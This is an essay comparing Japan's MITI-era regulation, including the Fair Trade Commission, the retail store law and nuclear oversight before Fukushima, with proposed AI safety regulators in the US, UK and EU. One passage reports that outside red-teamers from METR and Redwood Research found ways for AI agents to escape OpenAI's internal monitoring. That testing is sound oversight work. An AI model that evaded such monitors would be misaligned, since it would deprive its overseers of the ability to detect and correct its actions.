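The Fair Trade Commission was the competition authority that might have restrained these cartels. The American occupation had modelled it on independent US agencies, giving it broad powers and commissioners whom the cabinet could not easily dismiss. Even so, some Japanese journalists called its record up to 1974 a "history of humiliation".

Part of the reason was that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party sided with MITI in every major dispute. When the Commission resisted a merger between the steelmakers Yawata and Fuji in 1968, leading party members threatened to reorganise it. The Commission then approved the merger with some changes.

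The Commission's staffing was also weak. Although it was legally independent, many of the people who ran it came from the ministries it was supposed to resist. By an unwritten rule, one of the five commissioners came from MITI, one from the Ministry of Finance and one from the Ministry of Justice. Seven of the first twelve chairmen were former Ministry of Finance officials. For at least thirty years after 1952, no judge, practising lawyer or law professor became a commissioner.

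After the oil crisis of 1973, prices jumped, household goods vanished from shops, and newspapers blamed big business. Under a new chairman, Takahashi Toshihide, the Japan Fair Trade Commission asked prosecutors to charge the oil companies, the first time it had sought criminal penalties for a cartel. In 1977 parliament gave the Commission the power to impose surcharges on companies in illegal price cartels, at 2 per cent of sales for manufacturers. The ruling party had only a narrow majority and could not block the bill.

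Takahashi had come from the Ministry of Finance, so an official's background does not determine how he will behave. His predecessors had most of the same legal powers, but the public was not as angry at the companies then, and the companies' allies in parliament were stronger. An AI office's independence may also depend less on its founding law than on how worried voters are in a given year.

### The Large-Scale Retail Stores Law

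MITI gave up the most control in retail. *Privatized Regulation* (Upham 1996) describes how MITI ran the Large-Scale Retail Stores Law of 1973, which parliament passed as a compromise between small shopkeepers, department stores and the new superstore chains. A company planning a large store had to notify MITI but did not need a permit. A local and a regional council, both made up of merchants, consumers and representatives of the public, then advised on whether the store should be smaller or keep shorter hours. MITI was supposed to weigh their advice against the interests of consumers and the wider industry before making a non-binding recommendation. If the company ignored the recommendation, MITI could issue an order. The process was meant to take eight months at most.

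In the first five years MITI let nearly 1,500 large stores open, roughly doubling the total. Small shopkeepers protested, and from 1979 MITI refused to accept a notification unless the company attached an agreement with the local merchants, which gave the merchants a veto. Parliament had not authorised this, and MITI later admitted that the blanket refusal was illegal. Negotiations came to take seven or eight years, occasionally ten. Merchants asked for cheap space inside the new store, large donations to their associations, or a promise not to stock certain goods or undercut local prices.

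Notifications for the largest class of store fell from 576 in 1979 to 132 in 1982. Consumers paid higher prices, and companies that wanted to enter a new area were delayed by years. The big chains that already had stores were fairly content, and the six largest superstore companies held the same ranking in 1988 as in 1982. The president of one regional chain said the restrictions were about right, because looser ones would let rivals in and tighter ones would stop him from expanding. The system was supposed to protect the smallest shops, but the number with fewer than three employees still fell by 9.3 per cent between 1982 and 1985. Upham thinks it would have fallen faster without the law.

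Objectors got no help from the courts. In Iwate Prefecture, 117 merchants sued in 1981 over a shopping centre that their local council had approved. They said the head of the chamber of commerce had filled the council with supporters of the project, which his son was running, and that MITI's representative had not attended a single meeting. Upham thinks they were largely right about the facts, but they lost. The courts held that the merchants had no legal interest at stake, and the appeal court added that a non-binding recommendation was not an official act they could challenge.

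American trade negotiators eventually forced a change, with support from the Japanese press, the main business federation and the Fair Trade Commission. In 1990 MITI agreed to accept every notification, which did not require a new law, and companies announced more than 900 large stores in the second half of that year. How councils reached decisions changed less than the results did. The chair of one regional council later said that there was "no objective basis" for deciding how much floor space to cut, and that members usually followed the local merchants.

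Upham argues that officials delegated so much because they then did not need the expertise to make a decision and could not easily be blamed for it. Officials in an AI office short of experts would have the same reasons to delegate. They could ask the established developers to agree on what a new developer must prove before releasing a model. Those developers know more than the office does, and their standards might well be good. But they could also choose tests that a small company cannot afford, or ask to see details of its model that it would rather keep secret.

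Upham also argues that these private arrangements last only where the members gain from cooperating. If he is right, agreements among AI developers would be most likely to survive if they keep competitors out and would tend to fail if they only cost the members money, which is the opposite of what a safety office would want.

### Government testers and the companies they test

Delegation is harder to avoid when the government has few experts of its own, and Britain is better placed in this respect than the United States. The AI Security Institute, founded by the British government in 2023, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

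The US centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing. Including a temporary loan, IFP counts about $15 million for 2026, but it estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do the work the administration has already given it. The administration has asked Congress for $28 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026), and a House committee has advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

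These sums are tiny next to the developers' resources. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, it takes in as much as the US centre's annual budget in about eighty minutes and the British institute's in less than half a day.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, because an overseer does not have to build models or serve customers. But good tests are also expensive. The AI Security Institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Under IFP's formula, even its $84 million version of the US centre would spend only about $6 million a year on computing, which may be too little if the institute is right.

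Pay is a harder problem than the total budget. Most offers at the British institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an advert copied by Jobs Radar. In its model for the US centre, IFP uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says senior researchers would have to earn more. MITI also paid less than industry, but it could offer prestige and a well-paid job afterwards. The British institute offers interesting work and, according to its advert, access to several models before their release.

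That access depends on the companies' goodwill and, unlike MITI's access to Japanese steelworks, on a foreign government's permission. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. According to press reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, and it reversed the decision in October.

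The US centre's independence is in doubt for a different reason. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior officials about reports that someone had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. By November it had stopped publishing them, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Johnson's model relied on politicians leaving the experts alone, and a centre that cannot publish an awkward finding is much less useful to anyone outside the White House. Some people think the reporting arrangement could still bring the centre more influence and money.

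Gifts from companies can also weaken a public body's independence. Britain is setting up a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to regulate the donors. But if the AI Security Institute came to rely on similar gifts, it would risk losing them by displeasing the companies that gave them.

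### Moving between government and developers

Japanese officials mostly moved to industry at the end of their careers, whereas in AI, people often start at a developer and then join the government. The AI Security Institute has senior staff who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could hardly do its job without people like them, because they know which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is evasive.

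Favours to industry may be a greater risk in an AI oversight office than they were at MITI, because the testers are younger. A MITI official moved to industry only once, and colleagues in the ministry helped decide where he went. A 32-year-old tester may expect, within a couple of years, to apply to the three or four developers whose models he tests, with no ministry involved in the move. Waiting periods would help, but a long one would deter many of the people the office needs. The office may do better to keep testers out of decisions about companies they have recently left or are talking to about a job, and to pay them enough that they are not in a hurry to leave.

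### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside experts can make up for some of what governments lack, but they also depend on developers for access. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

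The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Two weeks later METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.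 This shows what close ties can achieve, since no outsider could have found these gaps without the company's help.

Outsiders cannot tell which account of the dismissals is right. Even if OpenAI's is entirely accurate, the company decided what counted as sensitive and what its staff could tell an evaluator. Employees elsewhere may now be more careful about what they say, whether or not anyone intended that. An AI office that learned about developers only through such conversations could lose its best sources without the developer refusing a request. A legal right to question staff in private, with protection for those who answer, would make the office less dependent on the company's consent.

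### Safety agreements between competitors

Developers could also share more of what they know with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, roughly the AI industry's equivalent of a Japanese trade association. Competition law generally allows them to warn each other about a security flaw or develop a common test, provided they do not also discuss prices or release dates.

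An agreement to delay models is much riskier, and good intentions are not a reliable defence in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that an association could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

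The Institute for Law & AI has blamed fear of antitrust enforcement for a lack of cooperation between developers on safety. It suggests a possible solution in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. The institute thinks such agreements could cover shared safety standards, or even a pause in training larger models. The Act needs periodic renewal and was due to expire in September 2025, but Hegseth was still threatening to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

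Section 708 requires antitrust officials to attend the meetings at which companies draw up an agreement, and it requires a full transcript, a safeguard that most of Japan's bypass statutes lacked. Such a transcript would have helped the judges in the Japanese oil cartel case. Japan's record of nearly 20,000 bypass cartels is a good reason to keep any AI exemption narrow and to give the competition authority a real say in it.

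### Who gets consulted

Having only a few frontier developers makes consultation easier, as Upham's study of television licences suggests. When several companies wanted a new channel, the Japanese ministry in charge told them to combine into a single applicant, so that it never had to choose between them. A Tokyo channel drew 159 applicants in 1991. But five national media groups dominated the industry and had dealt with each other many times, so bargaining was simpler than in retailing, where each new store brought a different set of merchants. An AI office could similarly meet every frontier developer in one room, and each would remember who had kept earlier promises.

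Companies that the oversight office does not consult still matter for safety. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open model, so if the closed developers agreed to hold back a dangerous ability, they might gain only a few months before someone else released it. An office that consulted only the leaders could also miss what smaller developers can afford, and the leaders would tend to tell it that their existing practices are the right standard.

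Hospitals, software users and workers would bear much of the harm from a bad decision, but they would not ordinarily attend a meeting about model testing. Inviting them may not be enough. Consumers had seats on Japan's retail councils from the beginning, but only the merchants could stop a store from opening.

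## One ministry as both promoter and safety regulator

MITI's approach to nuclear power put much more at risk than its policy of letting shopkeepers decide where a superstore could open, which raised prices for consumers. Of everything MITI regulated, nuclear power probably most resembles frontier AI. A few large companies ran a dangerous technology that they understood better than officials did, and the ministry overseeing its safety also promoted it. Nuclear power is therefore the best Japanese test of the model as a form of safety oversight, and that test ended with the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

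### How METI came to house the safety regulator

In the mid-1950s, Japan decided to develop nuclear power, and MITI became its main promoter. After the oil shock of 1973, the ministry's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy wanted reactors to replace imported oil. Under three laws passed in 1974, a tax on electricity paid for grants to towns that accepted power stations.

MITI took over safety reviews of commercial reactors in 1978, in a reorganisation prompted by a radiation leak on the nuclear ship *Mutsu*. Parliament also created a Nuclear Safety Commission to check the ministry's reviews, but the Commission could not give orders to power companies. In 2001 MITI's successor, METI, gathered its safety staff into the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It attached NISA to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the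 two as part of the ministry's usual staff rotation.

Outsiders could easily miss the conflict. In 2007, reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that NISA was effectively independent of Japan's energy agency, though they suggested the law could make this clearer. That same year, NISA asked Chubu Electric to have local people ask favourable questions at a public meeting about using plutonium fuel in its reactors. Chubu did not disclose the request until 2011.

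### The falsified inspection records

In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric, wrote to MITI about the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had hidden cracks that he found in a steam dryer in 1989. MITI officials told TEPCO about the allegation and gave the company information that identified him. TEPCO was unhelpful, and the investigation took two years.

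In August 2002 NISA announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection or repair records at three TEPCO plants. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned. Investigators then learned that in 1991 and 1992 staff had pumped air into the containment vessel of Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor so that it would pass a leak test. NISA ordered TEPCO to close that reactor for a year, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut all seventeen of its reactors for inspection.

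So NISA could act firmly once the facts were public, but it had trouble finding them out. MITI's ties to industry were supposed to give officials good information. In this case it came from an outsider, and officials' habit of going to the company first slowed them down and exposed him. An AI office that forwarded an employee's complaint to the developer for comment could likewise delay its own investigation and expose the employee.

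A gap in the rules also gave the companies a reason to lie. Japan had no standard for how much wear was acceptable in a running reactor, so an engineer who reported a harmless crack risked causing a long shutdown. The government added such a standard in 2003, increased the penalties for concealment and set up a technical body to support NISA. It kept NISA inside METI, although the governor of Fukushima, Sato Eisaku, was calling for the two to be separated.

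### Tsunami warnings

In July 2002 the government's earthquake research body warned that a very large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the north-east coast. It estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole zone and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch.

A 6 per cent chance over 30 years is roughly one in 500 each year. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission proposed limiting the chance of serious damage to a reactor core to about one in 10,000 a year. Even if only one in ten such earthquakes had flooded Fukushima Daiichi, the risk from this cause alone would have been about twice the proposed limit.

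NISA asked TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate what such an earthquake would do to its plants. TEPCO objected, and NISA dropped the request. In 2006, a study group that included NISA staff learned that a wave one metre above ground level could cut off all power at one of the Fukushima reactors. TEPCO made the calculation in 2008 and got a wave height of 15.7 metres, at a site where the first four reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. Its executives decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method further. They gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

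In 2006, NISA asked all operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO privately postponed its completion date to 2016, and NISA did not make it move faster.

### Severe accidents and voluntary measures

A severe accident is one that goes beyond what a plant's designers planned for, such as a long loss of all electric power. In 1992 MITI used administrative guidance to ask the power companies to prepare for severe accidents, but it left the measures voluntary. The companies took about ten years to finish, and their measures dealt mainly with equipment failures and mistakes inside the plant, leaving out earthquakes and tsunamis.

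Officials had a motive for keeping the request voluntary. A legal requirement would have implied that the reactors they had already licensed were not safe enough, and opponents could have used that in court. The companies had the same worry and were also concerned about the cost of refitting old plants. This shared interest between regulator and industry worked against safety without any need for bribery.

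A comparison with the United States poses a problem for defenders of guidance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American regulator ordered nuclear plants to prepare to lose large areas of a site, including by keeping portable equipment ready. American officials described these measures to NISA, which did not pass them on to the Japanese companies.

### What the Diet's commission concluded

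On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power, and about fifty minutes later a tsunami of up to 15 metres flooded most of its backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactor cores melted, and around 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, NAIIC (2012), was the most powerful of several inquiries into the accident. It was the first independent commission that the Diet had ever chartered, and it could demand documents. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission's ten members, who included a seismologist, two lawyers and a journalist, held 900 hours of hearings.

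The Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco" and called the accident "clearly 'man-made'" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2012). The commission thought the accident could and should have been avoided, according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*. It also described NISA's relationship with TEPCO as regulatory capture.

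The commission's best evidence of regulatory capture concerned the loss of electric power. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should have to survive a long blackout. It decided they shouldn't, and asked the power companies to draft the justification. NISA ignored several requests for the documents, and the investigators got them only by invoking their legal powers. They concluded that regulators had let operators apply rules voluntarily, and that the regulators' supposed independence was "a mockery".

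They also found that NISA lacked expertise. This matters for the MITI model, whose appeal depends on able officials inside a powerful ministry. NISA had the ministry's backing, but many of its staff were generalists who soon moved to other posts, and the companies they regulated had far more engineers.

Judges have disagreed about how much difference a better regulator would have made. In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled, by three judges to one, that the state did not owe evacuees damages. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from more directions. The dissenting judge thought that officials could also have required watertight buildings. The majority's point about the wall is reasonable, but it leaves out much of the case against NISA, because portable generators and batteries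 on high ground would have helped whatever the height of the wave.

### The argument over culture

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a different kind of explanation in the preface to the English summary. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and attributed it to obedience, reluctance to question authority, and other habits of Japanese culture. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* treated this as the main finding and reported that the commission had blamed the culture rather than any one organisation.

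In its formal conclusions, the commission instead blamed the organisations and the regulatory system, and the preface to the Japanese version did not contain the passage about culture. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialised in Japan, objected in the Financial Times in July 2012 that blaming culture is a cop-out, because then nobody has to take responsibility. He saw similar group loyalty among the American bankers behind the 2008 financial crisis.

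Two other Japanese plants avoided meltdowns in the same tsunami, which is evidence against blaming Japanese culture for the accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Onagawa plant was nearer to the earthquake and met a tsunami about as high, but it stood nearly 15 metres above the sea because engineers at its owner, Tohoku Electric, had insisted on a high site decades earlier. At Tokai, further south, the operator was raising the wall around its seawater pumps because Ibaraki Prefecture had published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The water rose above the height of the old wall but not the new one, and enough pumps survived to cool the reactor.

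Onagawa and Tokai also complicate the institutional explanation, since NISA regulated them too. Weak regulation left each plant's safety dependent on how careful its owner was, but it did not make an accident inevitable. A regulator exists so that the public does not have to rely on the owner's care. On balance, the institutional explanation still seems much stronger, because it rests on incentives that would affect officials anywhere, and the United States had already had trouble with the same arrangement.

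### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In 2012, parliament replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened that September. The law places the NRA under the Ministry of the Environment but lets it make its own decisions. The prime minister appoints its chairman and four commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses. A "no-return rule" bars staff from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power, although parliament allowed exceptions for the first five years.

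The NRA made severe-accident measures compulsory in 2013 and applied the new standards to existing reactors. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the second reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. This was its first refusal under the new standards, and NISA seems very unlikely to have made a similar decision against an operator.

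The separation has since weakened a little. In 2022, NRA staff held seven undisclosed meetings with METI's energy agency about letting reactors run longer, before the commissioners took up the question. The three most senior officials on the NRA's staff had all come from METI. Parliament then moved the limit on reactors' operating lives into a law that METI administers, although one NRA commissioner had objected to the related safety rules.

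A new regulator can also keep old practices. The think tank Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and a pass counts as proof of safety. It contrasts this with the American approach of setting an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and letting the company decide how to meet it. Moving officials to another ministry does not by itself get them to ask whether the tasks they set address the real danger.

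### How the United States split its Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. By the early 1970s the AEC was losing credibility. Long public hearings on emergency cooling systems showed that some of its own specialists doubted the safety criteria it was defending.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Its regulatory staff became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its promotional work went to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress acted partly for safety and partly because, after the oil shock, it wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing energy.

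The split kept the expertise because the regulatory staff moved together, but they also took their attitudes with them. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, four years after the split. The serious reforms came after that accident.

The law protects the independence of the NRC's five commissioners by giving them fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. This protection is weaker if a president can ignore it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving such a cause.

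### Is separation worth the cost?

Promotion and safety will conflict in any system. If one minister weighs them inside one ministry, the public sees only the result. When a separate regulator refuses something that the promoting ministry wants, the disagreement is visible, and parliament or the press can ask who is right. I think this visibility is a better argument for separation than the hope that separate officials will be more honest.

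The Japanese record gives little support to the argument that a regulator separated from the promoting ministry will know less. Defenders of a combined ministry say that engineers want to work where things get built, and that companies talk more freely to officials who can help them. But NISA was short of experts, TEPCO withheld its tsunami figure from NISA for three years, and the false records came to light only when an outsider revealed them. The NRA gets detailed information because companies cannot restart a reactor without supplying it, and it streams most of its review meetings online.

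The worry that a separate regulator would lack influence is more serious. METI had much more influence in the cabinet than the Ministry of the Environment does, and other ministries can ignore a small separate agency. But METI's influence did NISA little good, because the minister who held it also wanted the reactors running. A regulator with its own power to refuse approval needs less support in the cabinet, but one that can only make requests may need a strong ministry behind it. Separation is therefore a poor fit with regulation by guidance. An AI office that relied on requests may need the powers of a ministry like Commerce, which would put it under a minister who also had an industry to promote.

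### American bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

American lawmakers have mostly chosen the department that promotes industry to oversee AI safety as well. The Commerce Department's job is to help American business grow and export, and in 2025 it negotiated a deal that gave the government about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. It also houses the US centre that tests AI models. In 2024 a group of senators proposed adding an AI Safety Review Office to the department. The title of their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggests that they readily combined promotion with safety regulation.

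Three serious bills were before Congress in early December 2026, and all would put a new regulator in Commerce, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. None is law. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026), and ARI has published a blueprint under which Commerce might lead.

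| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers, which the largest developers must hire | On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | By refusing the approval that an advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | When release seems unacceptably dangerous |
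| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators, whom developers may pay | On an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | By an emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator its own knowledge and power to act. It would let the US centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

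The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of the problem with Commerce. Under the July text, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this official, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill also gave the office no budget and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for specialists, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

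The July text does contain safeguards, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model, first provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can also go to court. Congress would receive every order, and its auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

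Most of these safeguards protect developers from a regulator that does too much, whereas NISA failed by doing too little. If a verifier warned the Secretary about a model that the administration was proud of and the Secretary did nothing, there would be no order for a court to review or for Congress to receive. The July text would also make the Secretary's order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds, so a worried official in another department could not step in. A simple remedy would be to require the Secretary to answer every such warning in writing, with a copy to Congress.

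The states could provide another check. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defended shared enforcement by state attorneys general on the ground that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure". The July text kept that enforcement but stopped states from adding certain safety duties. As of December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Representative Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Tokai case favours this approach, because a prefecture's estimate, not NISA's, got the wall raised.

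Private verifiers would take testing out of Commerce's hands, but a verifier that the developer chooses and pays has its own reasons to be lenient. Even if payment may not depend on the results, as Anthropic's draft requires, a developer could hire a more lenient verifier next time. ARI would have the government do all the examining at first, with a standing team for each developer like the ones the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks. If private verifiers later replaced most of that work, two would examine each type of risk, and the government would choose one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has the staff to keep up with every release.

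Other departments have conflicts too. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would put compulsory testing in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department has weapons scientists and some of the world's largest computers, but it inherited the AEC's promotional role and now promotes AI for science. A July 2026 bill, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down dangerous systems. Homeland Security has less of an industry to promote, but also less experience testing models.

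An independent commission would be the closest equivalent to the NRC or the NRA, but none of the three main bills would create one. It would take time to set up, and the US centre is too small to split easily. Congress could still do as it did in 1974 and move the centre's testers together into a new body, with fixed terms for its leaders, its own budget and the right to publish its findings. If the regulator has to start in Commerce because speed matters most, the first law could include those protections. Japan had a good chance to separate NISA after the 2002 scandal but waited until after the accident.

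### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Union has also combined AI promotion and regulation in one body. The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 inside the department responsible for digital policy. One part of the office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and others support AI research and help European companies adopt the technology. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

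The Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias, but it does not make the AI Office independent of the Commission. The main protections come from outside the office. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model, which makes a warning harder to suppress, and the EU's Court of Justice can review fines. As with the FRONTIER Act, court review is more useful to a company that the office has punished than to someone who thinks the office should have acted.

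Europe's conflict of interest differs from METI's because most frontier developers are American, which gives the Commission less reason to shield them than METI had to shield TEPCO. If the Commission is lenient, it is more likely to be because Washington threatens tariffs over a fine, or because it wants European developers such as Mistral to catch up. A separate agency would be better placed to resist pressure to help European developers than pressure over tariffs, since the Commission would still conduct the trade negotiations.

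## The political, legal and cultural conditions of postwar Japan

An AI office's success will depend on its country's politics, courts and capital markets as well as its design. MITI worked under unusually favourable conditions. One party governed through most of the ministry's most successful years, companies seldom sued, and most of them raised their money and sold their products in Japan. Many Western writers also said that Japanese companies were culturally inclined to obey. If MITI's requests worked only because of these conditions, an office in Washington that copied its methods would probably achieve less.

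### One party in power for 38 years

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) formed in 1955 and governed without a break until 1993. A company that disliked a request from MITI could not count on an election to bring in a friendlier government. It also had reason to trust the ministry's promises, because the party behind them would probably still be in office ten years later.

The LDP's long rule also gave officials more freedom. In *Dismantling the "Developmental State"?*, a comparison of administrative law in Japan and South Korea, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg writes that the party left detailed decisions to the ministries and let them draft most legislation. By one estimate he cites, administrative guidance once made up 80 per cent of what the Japanese bureaucracy did. The party could safely delegate this much because it expected to stay in power long enough to discipline officials who strayed.

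In the United States, the presidency changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order made AI developers report safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A developer that can delay complying for two years may never have to comply. A developer that cooperates cannot be sure that the next administration will value its cooperation, so it has less to gain from government goodwill than companies in Japan did. China, which also has advanced developers, has had the same ruling party since 1949.

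### A national aim that few people opposed

In 1960 the Japanese government announced a plan to double the size of the economy within ten years, and it doubled in less. Growth made MITI's work easier because nearly everyone could share in it. Ginsburg explains that when a new group challenged the LDP, the party could buy it off with part of the extra revenue. A company might likewise accept a smaller share of a market that was growing much larger.

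After growth slowed, these groups had to fight over a fixed amount. They became less willing to rely on private understandings with officials and wanted bargains they could enforce.

There is no comparable agreement about AI. Some Americans want the government to slow the development of the most capable models, and others fear that any delay would help China. Even officials in the same government can want opposite things. One department tests models for dangers, while another punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions. A safety office also has no growing revenue to share with the companies it delays. Agreement seems easier to reach on a narrower aim, such as keeping models from helping people make biological weapons.

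### Officials who outlasted their ministers

MITI's ministers often stayed only a year or so, while its career officials stayed for decades. A company that misled an official could expect to deal with him again when he held a more senior post. The official could also make bargains that took years to produce results.

Long careers can also weaken politicians' control. Ginsburg points out that officials who expect to outlast a government can delay its policies until the next one arrives. South Korean presidents faced this problem after 1987, when a new constitution limited them to a single five-year term. Japanese officials had less to gain from waiting, because the LDP would also form the next government.

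An American president appoints roughly 4,000 people, including the heads of most agencies and often several layers of staff below them. The US testing centre has changed directors in quick succession, and a developer dealing with an office like that may well have staff who remember further back than the officials do.

### Money and customers at home

Large Japanese companies in the 1950s and 1960s relied heavily on bank loans, and the government controlled the flow of capital across the border. Even if Miwa and Ramseyer are right that officials could not steer the banks' lending, a company that fell out with the Japanese banks had few other sources of funding. The banks took advantage of this through their clearinghouse, whose rules barred banks from doing any business with a company that had twice defaulted on its promissory notes or cheques.

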